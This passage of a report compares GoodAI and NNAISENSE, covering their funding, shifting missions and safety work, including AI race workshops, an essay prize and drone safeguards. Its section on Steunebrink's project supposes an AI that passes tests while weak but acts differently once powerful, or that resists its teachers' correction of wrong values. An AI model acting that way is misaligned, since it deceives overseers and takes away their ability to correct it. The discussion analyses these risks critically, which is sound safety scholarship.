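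The first grant went to a group in Prague led by Tomáš Mikolov, who had been on the jury of the General AI Challenge. CIIRC CTU's *Tomáš Mikolov awarded GoodAI grant for exploring how novel behaviors arise* gives the amount as $24,000, or 8% of the fund. At the costs assumed above, this would pay one researcher for three to six months. To find out which features of a maze and of an agent lead to new behaviour, the group planned to put agents in virtual mazes and reward them for reaching new places or behaving differently from the other agents, rather than for completing a set task. A program that seeks novelty may still learn when rewards are very rare, a problem GoodAI had tried to solve with a curriculum.

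### NNAISENSE's investors and customers

NNAISENSE announced its first round of venture capital in January 2017. The investor was Alma Mundi Ventures, a Spanish firm that invested between $500,000 and $5 million in each company it chose, according to Startupticker. Bloomberg Businessweek reported that the firm invested "a few million dollars" in NNAISENSE. NNAISENSE planned to spend the money on hiring engineers and researchers for its customers in manufacturing and finance. Jürgen Schmidhuber also needed money to keep his existing staff, since companies such as DeepMind could offer them more.

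The second round took more than a year. Printed Electronics Now's *SCHOTT invests in AI start-up NNAISENSE* (2018) reported that the German glass maker SCHOTT had taken a leading role and would get a board seat. Its finance chief, Jens Schulte, expected the partnership to raise productivity in SCHOTT's plants. When the round closed, NNAISENSE named Samsung's venture arm as the lead investor. FemTech Health's *NNAISENSE Company* dates the last investment to 18 December 2019 and counts six investors. That count matches the five in the table below plus TRUMPF, a German maker of machine tools and lasers, which lists NNAISENSE among its venture investments.

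| Date | Event | Named investors | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2017 | Series A | Alma Mundi Ventures | A few million dollars |
| November 2018 | Series B opens | SCHOTT | Not public |
| December 2019 | Series B closes | Samsung Ventures, the energy company Repsol, SCHOTT, Alma Mundi and Metaplanet | Not public |
| October 2025 | Sale of the company | ACATIS | Not public |

Metaplanet is the investment company of Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype. It invested in NNAISENSE before the second round ended, though the company does not give a date.

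Customers may have mattered more to NNAISENSE than investors did. The start-up database startups.one.gob.es estimates the company's revenue at $3.8 million a year from 2019 to 2021 and $3.0 million in 2022. The repeated figure looks like a guess rather than something taken from accounts. If the estimates are about right, NNAISENSE took in $14.4 million over the four years, more than Rosa's original investment in GoodAI. The company had 25 employees in 2018, so $3.8 million would be about $150,000 per employee. That could have covered most of the running costs, in which case NNAISENSE depended on its customers from one year to the next.

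### What each company said it was for

GoodAI's early mission was to develop general AI "as fast as possible" to help humanity and understand the universe. The later version no longer mentions speed or understanding the universe, and gives general AI a more practical purpose. NNAISENSE's descriptions changed more. DataCareer's undated profile of the company mentions three years of work with customers, and TWIML AI's *LSTMs, Plus a Deep Learning History Lesson with Jürgen Schmidhuber* quotes some of the same wording in August 2017. The profile on Startupticker.ch mentions five years of such work, so NNAISENSE probably wrote it in 2019 or 2020.

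| Date | Company | Stated purpose | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2015 | GoodAI | Develop general AI, help humanity and learn about the universe | Rosa |
| November 2020 | GoodAI | The same, "as fast as possible" | DLR |
| After November 2020 | GoodAI | Build general AI that will automate cognitive processes in science, technology and business | GoodAI |
| About 2017 | NNAISENSE | Automation, with the "ultimate goal of marketing general-purpose AIs" | DataCareer |
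| November 2018 | NNAISENSE | Industrial production, with general-purpose AI as the ultimate goal | Printed Electronics Now |
| December 2019 | NNAISENSE | Inspection, modelling and control of industrial processes | NNAISENSE |
| About 2020 | NNAISENSE | "Formed in 2014" to build networks for industrial processes | Startupticker.ch |
| November 2022 | NNAISENSE | "Applied AGI" for industry | Greater Zurich Area |
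| October 2025 | NNAISENSE | A model of financial markets, only for ACATIS | ACATIS |

GoodAI's new wording is probably older than its work on long-term memory, because it describes the grants programme as still running, while a passage on the same page about the 2024 memory test describes the grants as past. General AI is also still the long-term goal. GoodAI's work therefore changed much more than its mission statement did.

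NNAISENSE changed both, and its profile from about 2020 also revises the company's history by giving industrial control as the reason it was founded. The industries listed in the profiles show how little of this was planned. The 2017 profile includes steel, finance, mobile devices and autonomous vehicles. The later one adds glass, robotics, 3D printing and renewable energy but omits finance, which became NNAISENSE's whole business about five years later.

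### Did the money change the missions?

Mission drift is a lasting shift in an organisation's work away from its original stated purpose. If money caused it at GoodAI or NNAISENSE, each change should have come soon after a new source of money appeared and suited whoever provided it.

The takeover fits the funding explanation very well. NNAISENSE's work narrowed to one product for one fund manager on the day ACATIS announced that it had bought the company.

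It is less clear whether investors explain NNAISENSE's move to industry. Schmidhuber still named general-purpose AI as the ultimate goal when SCHOTT invested. Thirteen months later, after Samsung and Repsol had joined, NNAISENSE no longer mentioned that goal in its announcement, and its chief executive, Faustino Gomez, talked instead about the strong business case for industrial automation. But the company already had customers in steel and car-making by 2017, so industrial investors may have picked it because it was already doing the work they wanted. A company announcing industrial investors would also emphasize industry anyway. In November 2022, NNAISENSE brought AGI back into its marketing, with no new investor to explain the change.

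If this explanation is right, GoodAI's mission should have stayed stable, because Rosa was the main source of money throughout. His mission statement did stay almost the same for at least five years, during which NNAISENSE dropped the reference to general AI from its own. But GoodAI gave up its search for a new learning method in the early 2020s, even though its owner hadn't changed. The amount of money may have mattered more than where it came from. The original $10 million had probably run out by then, which would help explain why GoodAI built on other companies' models instead of paying to train its own, and why it chose products it might be able to sell.

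### Did language models?

If the success of large language models caused the changes, they should have come after GPT-3 appeared in 2020 and involved language models. GoodAI's change meets both conditions, and Rosa said that GPT-3 changed his mind. His statement is the strongest direct evidence for any of the explanations, though he made it several years later.

Even so, GoodAI had decided to make a game before it adopted language models for it. Rosa told prg.ai that the original idea was a game about training agents until they could act on their own, and that the team had only recently switched to pretrained language models. He also described drones in that interview as a way to put the company's research on groups of agents to practical use. Both projects therefore had roots in GoodAI's earlier work.

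The timing doesn't fit this explanation for NNAISENSE, which was describing itself in purely industrial terms by December 2019, before GPT-3 existed. Its estimated revenue fell by 21% in 2022, but ChatGPT can't have caused much of the drop because it only came out on 30 November of that year. Language models might have partly influenced the move into finance, since they made generative AI easier to sell, and the name "Large Investing Model" clearly echoes "large language model". But ACATIS had already been using NNAISENSE's programs for years by then.

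### Did the founders' own interests?

Rosa was interested in games well before GoodAI turned to them. When he announced the company in July 2015, he planned to add its technology to Space Engineers and Medieval Engineers within months. Players would design a brain for a character such as a peasant, then train it with rewards and punishments or let it copy them. He expected this to make the games more fun and give GoodAI "access to millions of new teachers". AI People, released nine years later, was a new attempt to combine games and AI.

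In his biography on the blog, Rosa describes himself as driven by "the need to create — games, AI agents, ideas", which also fits this. He told prg.ai that some of his staff were passionate about drones.

Rosa's interests explain GoodAI's choice of games well, but GPT-3 better explains the timing of the change. He had the same interests in 2014, so they can't explain a change around 2021. They are also broad enough to fit almost anything GoodAI might have done.

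NNAISENSE's customers and new owner explain more of its history than its founders' ambitions do. In 2018 Schmidhuber, one of the founders, was still talking about general AI while the company sold software to factories. His influence may have faded later, since he is no longer its president, and another founder, Jan Koutník, left in January 2023. These changes could have made it easier for the company to specialise in finance, but it was already describing its work as industrial while Koutník was there.

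### Were the products always steps to general AI?

Both companies could argue that their missions never changed, because they had always planned to reach general AI through products. On that view, learning to run a glass furnace is reasonable practice for building general AI. There is good early evidence of such a plan. Rosa listed commercial uses among his short-term goals in April 2015, and later told prg.ai that a company has to test its ideas, usually on business problems. Schmidhuber told Bloomberg Businessweek that "the real money will be made when you have machines building machines", and he wanted an AI that could make an iPhone.

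A product can help research by funding it or by being part of it. GoodAI's chatbots and loan predictions could only have funded it. They were separate narrow systems, and Rosa had said that he did not want to build general AI by adding up such projects. AI People and the drones can more plausibly count as research, because both need an agent that can pursue a goal over many steps, and GoodAI can reuse what it learns from one in the other.

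NNAISENSE's case was reasonable in 2018, when it hoped that its stock-picking program, Quantenstein, would pay for future research. That case is hard to make now that the company develops its model only for ACATIS. The sale reversed the earlier plan, and the research now serves to improve the investing.

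## How much attention did each company give to safety?

GoodAI gave the safety of general AI far more public attention than NNAISENSE did, most of it between 2016 and 2018. It planned a safety roadmap, founded an institute that studied the AI race, and paid for essays on how to prevent such a race. NNAISENSE has no known safety policy, although co-founder Bas Steunebrink ran a safety project at IDSIA.

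The *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) counted 72 active projects to build general AI, including GoodAI and NNAISENSE, and found that most were not active on safety. A project could qualify as active just by stating its support for other people's safety work. But the survey relied on public information, so a company that worked on safety without announcing it would have looked inactive.

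### GoodAI's safety roadmap

GoodAI's 2016 roadmap had a part on safety and the future, where the company meant to list the dangers it expected on the way to general AI and how it would reduce them. Rosa and Feyereisl also described this part as a statement of openness that would build trust among developers.

The 2016 framework contains only one technical argument about safety, which uses the example of a child on her way to the airport. The argument is that an agent with general skills will tend to reuse them, so it is less likely to invent a harmful strategy.

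Rosa and Feyereisl cite Jessica Taylor's 2016 paper on quantilizers in support. A quantilizer is a proposed kind of AI that considers a range of ordinary plans, such as those a person might choose, and picks at random from the highest-scoring 10%, for example. If 1 ordinary plan in 10,000 is harmful, the chance of picking a harmful one is at most 1 in 1,000, even if the harmful plans score very well. An agent that always took the highest-scoring plan might choose a harmful one every time.

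Gradual learning sets no such limit. The agent prefers familiar skills only because new ones are hard to find, and they become easier to find as it improves. In the later stages of GoodAI's plan, the agent learns to explore effectively and then improves itself beyond human level. Its preference for familiar skills would therefore protect people least when it was most capable. Familiar skills can also be harmful in new combinations. For example, a robot that can walk, open doors and carry things has most of the skills it needs to burgle a house.

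The argument is reasonable for a simple agent in a familiar environment, but weak for general AI. Rosa and Feyereisl claimed only that gradual learning "could" reduce the chance of harmful strategies, and they did not test this claim.

### The AI Roadmap Institute

GoodAI launched the AI Roadmap Institute in December 2016 at a machine-learning workshop in Barcelona. Its original job was to put different groups' research plans into a common form, so researchers could see where the plans agreed and what was missing.

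The institute soon took up safety too, though speed remained a theme. GoodAI lists an April 2017 workshop on "accelerating" the search for general AI and a talk on 10 May called "How to get to general AI fast?" Less than three weeks after the talk, the institute held a workshop in Prague on how to prevent a race between AI developers.

In *Avoiding the Precipice* (2017), Afanasjeva, Feyereisl and colleagues expected the first general AI to improve so quickly that nobody else could catch up. A developer who believes this has a strong reason to finish first, and safety work would delay it.

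In an invented example, two equally good companies, A and B, are racing to build general AI, and a safe win is worth 100 to the winner. The chance of a disaster that leaves both companies with nothing is 5% if the winner has done its safety work and 25% if it has skipped it. If only one company skips the work, it has a 90% chance of winning. If both do the work or both skip it, each has a 50% chance.

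| Choices | A's average gain | B's average gain | Gain for each if the winner shares equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both do the safety work | 47.5 | 47.5 | 47.5 |
| A skips it, B does it | 67.5 | 9.5 | 38.5 |
| Both skip it | 37.5 | 37.5 | 37.5 |

If the winner keeps everything, each company does better by skipping safety work, whatever its rival does. Both therefore skip it and end up worse off than if both had done it. If the winner shares equally, each company does better by doing the safety work.

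The workshop's report includes two diagrams of how a race might develop. One covers the years before general AI. The other, which GoodAI drew before the workshop, follows an imaginary company that has just built the first general AI, and colours the possible outcomes like traffic lights. The Prague group suggested that developers begin by cooperating on matters with little commercial value, and proposed a free "AI safety helpline" that anyone could use without revealing who they were or what they were building.

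Afanasjeva and colleagues warned that some forms of cooperation might make AI less safe. They cited a 2016 model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman in which teams take greater risks when they know more about one another's progress. This is awkward for GoodAI, which wanted developers to be as open as possible about their roadmaps. Companies might encourage such risk-taking by publishing how close they are to general AI, though probably not by publishing their safety methods.

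### Building fast while warning against a race

GoodAI's mission at the time was to develop general AI "as fast as possible" to help humanity. In September 2017, Rosa (2017) also wrote that it was vital to bring safety "to the top of the agenda". The two aims conflict if speed leaves less time for safety work.

GoodAI came close to acknowledging this after a second workshop, held in Tokyo that October. In their report, Rosa, Afanasjeva and Millership gave examples of motives that could start a race, including the wish to develop powerful AI "as fast as possible to help humanity", which is almost exactly GoodAI's mission.

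They answered that guiding a race may be better than avoiding it, because competition can keep developers focused and bring out the best solutions. The aim should be to make coming second acceptable, so that nobody has to win by any means. Equal sharing does this in the example, but somebody has to make the winner share, and the report leaves open how to do that.

GoodAI could also have argued that slowing down alone would achieve little, because it had about 20 researchers and its rivals had far more. That is true, but most developers could make the same excuse, and the race would continue if they did. GoodAI did not say what it would do if its safety work fell behind. A promise to stop at a defined point would have been better evidence that it put safety before speed.

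The Tokyo report also warns that scare stories in the media could lead to excessive regulation. It compares this with banning alcohol or gambling, which can drive people to illegal suppliers. GoodAI had a stake in this, since strict rules would have applied to its own research. But the report accepts that good regulation can reduce harm, and its listed participants include people from outside the industry, such as Jaan Tallinn, whose investment company backed NNAISENSE. The University of Tokyo's *Beneficial AI Tokyo* describes a conference where Olga Afanasjeva, GoodAI's chief operating officer, spoke on a panel chaired by Tallinn. The conference participants endorsed a statement on cooperation.

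By November 2017, the stated aims of GoodAI's projects had come to include the word "safe". The institute aimed to speed up the search for "safe human-level artificial intelligence", and the General AI Challenge aimed to speed up the search for "safe and beneficial" general AI. But GoodAI's own mission, as worded in November 2020, still called for speed and did not mention safety.

### Solving the AI Race

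In the second round of the General AI Challenge, GoodAI asked the public how to prevent two results of an AI race: developers neglecting safety or breaking agreements, and a small group keeping the benefits for itself. GoodAI had planned to open the round in November 2017 as "AI Race Avoidance". It postponed the start to involve more partners, and it changed the name because it no longer proposed to avoid the race altogether.

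According to GoodAI's *Solving the AI Race*, the round ran from 18 January to 18 May 2018. It drew 194 registrations from 41 countries and received 59 entries. About 30% of registrants submitted an entry, compared with less than 3% in the first round, probably because writing an essay takes much less work than building a learning agent.

GoodAI made an anonymous shortlist for five judges: Rosa, the investor Rodolfo Rosini, and the academics Danit Gal, Virginia Dignum and Roman Yampolskiy. They scored each entry from 0 to 3 on five criteria:

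- Impact: how much it could improve humanity's chances of a good future.
- Feasibility: how practical it would be.
- Acceptance: how likely developers and others would be to adopt it.
- Integrity: how ethical it was, including whether it put anyone at a disadvantage.
- Novelty: whether anyone had suggested it before.

GoodAI originally planned a separate prize judged by industry leaders, to find out whether companies would accept the ideas. In the final version, the judges had to estimate this themselves. The criteria also favoured proposals that many people could agree to, which may have counted against proposals for strict rules on the companies most likely to cause trouble.

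Six entries shared $15,000, as Rosa (2018), in *Solving the AI Race finalists*, announced that July. Worley (2018), in *Solving the AI Race Finalists*, lists the winners:

| Winner | Subject of the entry | Prize |
|---|---|---|
| Kesavan Athimoolam | Reducing the problems of an AI race | $3,000 |
| Alexey Turchin and David Denkenberger | A classification of global solutions | $3,000 |
| Ehrik Aldana | A theory of international coordination | $3,000 |
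| David Klimek | A framework for managing risks | $2,000 |
| Gordon Worley | Self-regulation | $2,000 |
| Morris Stuttard and Anastasia Slabukho | A guild for AI engineers | $2,000 |

Worley proposed that AI developers set up a body to regulate themselves. In the hypothetical race, a penalty of more than 28 for skipping safety work would make caution the better choice whatever the rival did. But such a body would have little power over developers that don't join, and a fine may not deter a company that expects to own the first general AI.

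Aldana's essay was about countries and treated their perceptions of AI's benefits and harms as part of the problem. The same example shows why perceptions matter. If both sides come to believe that skipping safety work leads to disaster 80% of the time instead of 25%, skipping it against a careful rival brings 18, compared with 47.5 for being careful too. But if the rival skips it, skipping still does slightly better, at 10 compared with 9.5. Better information about the danger therefore helps, but each side will still be careful only if it trusts the other to be careful.

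Turchin and Denkenberger observed that making one AI safe does not stop somebody else from building a dangerous one, so a global solution has to cover every AI in the world. They sorted the options into groups, such as banning general AI, using the first one to prevent others, or having many AIs keep one another in check. The groups are useful for comparing proposals, but every option requires either worldwide agreement or an AI that is already safe.

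The judges concluded that no entry was a complete solution. Rosa planned another round with measurable goals and tests of whether the solutions would hold up, but the Challenge ended before it took place. The most concrete result was a longer version of Turchin and Denkenberger's work, which they published with Brian Green in 2019. It appeared in a special issue of a journal that Yampolskiy was editing, after he invited the winners to submit papers. No company or government is known to have adopted any of the proposals.

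GoodAI continued to discuss the subject with people outside the field. Its *Report from Future with AI Workshop, Berlin* (2018) lists participants from Microsoft, Reuters and the German armed forces' planning office.

### The Human-Level AI conference

In August 2018, GoodAI helped organise the Human-Level AI conference in Prague, which combined three existing conferences. Five of the prize winners attended and discussed their ideas with researchers and officials, including Irakli Beridze of the United Nations and Hava Siegelmann of DARPA, the US military research agency.

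Afanasjeva told Velinger (2018), in *Prague meeting brings together top researchers in artificial intelligence*, that she supported testing AI in a closed environment and having an emergency shutdown button, but thought it more important for the AI to learn human values. For example, a robot asked to fetch something from the next room should not break through the wall. This is close to the framework's argument about the child on her way to the airport, because in both cases the agent is safer if it reaches its goal in a way people would expect.

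She did not describe how GoodAI would teach an agent such values or check that it had learned them. The question seemed urgent to many attendees. In a survey during the conference, more than 40% of respondents expected human-level AI within five to ten years, or by 2028 at the latest.

### From a weapons ban to dual-use drones

In August 2017, Rosa and all five founders of NNAISENSE signed *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, from the Future of Life Institute. The letter asked governments to prevent an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons and protect civilians from their misuse. It is the clearest public position on AI risk shared by the two companies' founders, though it concerns weapons and not general AI.

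In *My view on the recent call to regulate autonomous weapons*, Rosa (2017) wrote that he was especially worried about cheap drones carrying explosives. By his figures, the United States had spent an average of $2.1 million on each soldier deployed in Afghanistan, while a drone could cost about $100, or 21,000 times less. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because it sets the price of a drone against the whole cost of keeping a soldier in the field. But even if each drone cost $10,000, a soldier would still cost 210 times as much.

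In 2017 Rosa opposed only military robots that decide for themselves whom to kill, so GoodAI's present openness to defence work does not contradict his position. His reasoning has changed more than his position. He argued then that countries should respect a ban even if others ignored it, just as the police do not use torture merely because the mafia does. GoodAI now justifies its drone swarms partly by arguing that somebody will build them anyway.

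GoodAI promises that a person will stay "in command" of its Prometheus drones by setting their goals and limits, while the drones fly and coordinate themselves. It also promises to publish performance figures and describe failures openly. These are sensible safeguards for a search-and-rescue drone. But the person in command may not see each decision, especially if the drones work without a signal, as GoodAI intends. On its product page, GoodAI does not rule out weapons or explain who would judge whether a military use fits "European security and democratic values".

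GoodAI's best-documented work on the safety of general AI dates from before 2019, though it may have done more since then without much publicity. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that have published a safety policy for their most advanced models, and neither GoodAI nor NNAISENSE is among them. This is weak evidence of neglect, because such policies are mainly for companies that train very powerful models, and GoodAI builds its agents mostly on other companies' models.

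### A safety project by one of NNAISENSE's founders

Steunebrink's project was more technical than most of GoodAI's safety work. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, recommended a $196,650 grant for it through a programme funded by Elon Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Bas Steunebrink*, names IDSIA as the institution responsible, so the project is not evidence of a policy at NNAISENSE.

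Steunebrink wanted to know how an AI that keeps changing itself could remain safe. One approach is to let it make a change only after proving mathematically that the change is good, but he saw three problems with this. First, a proof depends on a simplified description of the world, which may not match the real one. Second, finding a useful change that the AI can also prove safe may take far too long. Third, by Löb's theorem, a result in logic, a consistent proof system cannot prove, in general, that whatever it proves is true. An AI that demanded such proofs might therefore trust each new version of itself less than the last.

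His alternative, experience-based AI, makes small, reversible changes, relying on each one more as the evidence for it grows and dropping it if it fails. NNAISENSE's founders had helped design AERA, which treats its rules in much the same way. People would raise an experience-based AI like a child, teaching it values and testing whether it kept to them in difficult situations. Depending on the results, they would move on, repeat the lesson or redesign the system.

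This improves on GoodAI's argument, which relied on the agent's habits, because Steunebrink wanted to test whether the agent's good behaviour survived under pressure. But learning from experience works only if the AI and its teachers survive the mistake. If a change first causes harm when the AI is running a power grid, it may be too late to undo it. An AI might also pass every test while it is weak and behave differently once it has more power.

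Steunebrink also wanted the AI to protect its values from interference. That would help if someone tried to corrupt it, but if the AI had learned the wrong values, it might resist its teachers' attempts to correct them.

In January 2017, Steunebrink spoke at an AI safety workshop as a member of both NNAISENSE and IDSIA. His talk had the same title as the 2013 paper on AERA by Nivel and colleagues. He called for distinguishing the people who build the first version of an AI from those who teach it. The distinction matters for responsibility because the builders of a system that learns for years cannot foresee everything it will learn.

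There is no known safety policy, safety paper or statement on the risks of general AI from NNAISENSE as a company. It may have had internal rules or agreed on safeguards with its customers, though a small private company would have little reason to publish them.

### Schmidhuber's view of the risk

Jürgen Schmidhuber expects general AI to bring great benefits. He told Bloomberg Businessweek that machines would take over work that poor children now do under "slavelike conditions", and that people would live longer, healthier and easier lives. He expects that there would later be trillions of AIs of many kinds, developing in ways that humans could not follow, and that anyone who chose to remain human would no longer "be a major decision-maker". These are his personal opinions and do not show what NNAISENSE did.

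He does not find this especially threatening. In talks and interviews, he has argued that very intelligent machines will be interested mainly in one another, just as people are more interested in other people than in ants. He also expects them to have little reason to fight over the Earth, because most of the usable material and energy is in space. At first, he thinks, they may even want to protect life because they are curious about it. If he is right, humans would lose their leading position but might remain safe and comfortable.

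The main objection is that AIs indifferent to people could still kill them, much as people destroy ants' nests to build roads without hating ants. Space contains far more resources than the Earth, but the Earth's are closer, so an AI might use them first. Schmidhuber also forecasts that humans will no longer make the major decisions, in which case they could not stop it. His argument gives a reason why AIs might leave people alone, but no way to ensure that they do.

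He also considers the development of general AI inevitable, and sees his own part in it as the result of a long competitive process. Even if it is inevitable, people may still be able to influence when it arrives and what values it has, so believing it is coming is a reason to work on safety.

### Reliable machines and safe general AI

NNAISENSE's industrial work required a different kind of safety. Its glass-furnace model had to make accurate predictions, and the operators could reject a bad recommendation. The model did not choose its own goals and could not stop people from switching it off. Making it more accurate would protect the customer's glass, but would not show how to control a system that can plan, act and improve itself in unforeseen situations.

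The 5% limit on each holding in ACATIS's new fund protects only the investors' money. GoodAI's work on collision avoidance makes a drone more reliable but does not determine which missions the drone should accept.

| | GoodAI | NNAISENSE |
|---|---|---|
| Plan for the safety of general AI | A safety roadmap, announced in 2016 | None known |
| Technical proposal | Teach general skills in order | None known from the company, but Steunebrink had a project at IDSIA |
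| Work on the AI race | Workshops, an essay contest and a conference session | None known |
| Autonomous weapons | Rosa signed the 2017 letter | All five founders signed the 2017 letter |
| Safeguards for current products | A person sets the drones' goals and limits | ACATIS limits the size of each holding |

GoodAI did more on safety as a company, but its spending on prizes was small. The $15,000 for essays equals 0.15% of Rosa's original investment, although this leaves out staff time and workshop costs. Steunebrink's grant was about 13 times as large, but it came from outside donors and went to IDSIA, so NNAISENSE can take little credit for it.
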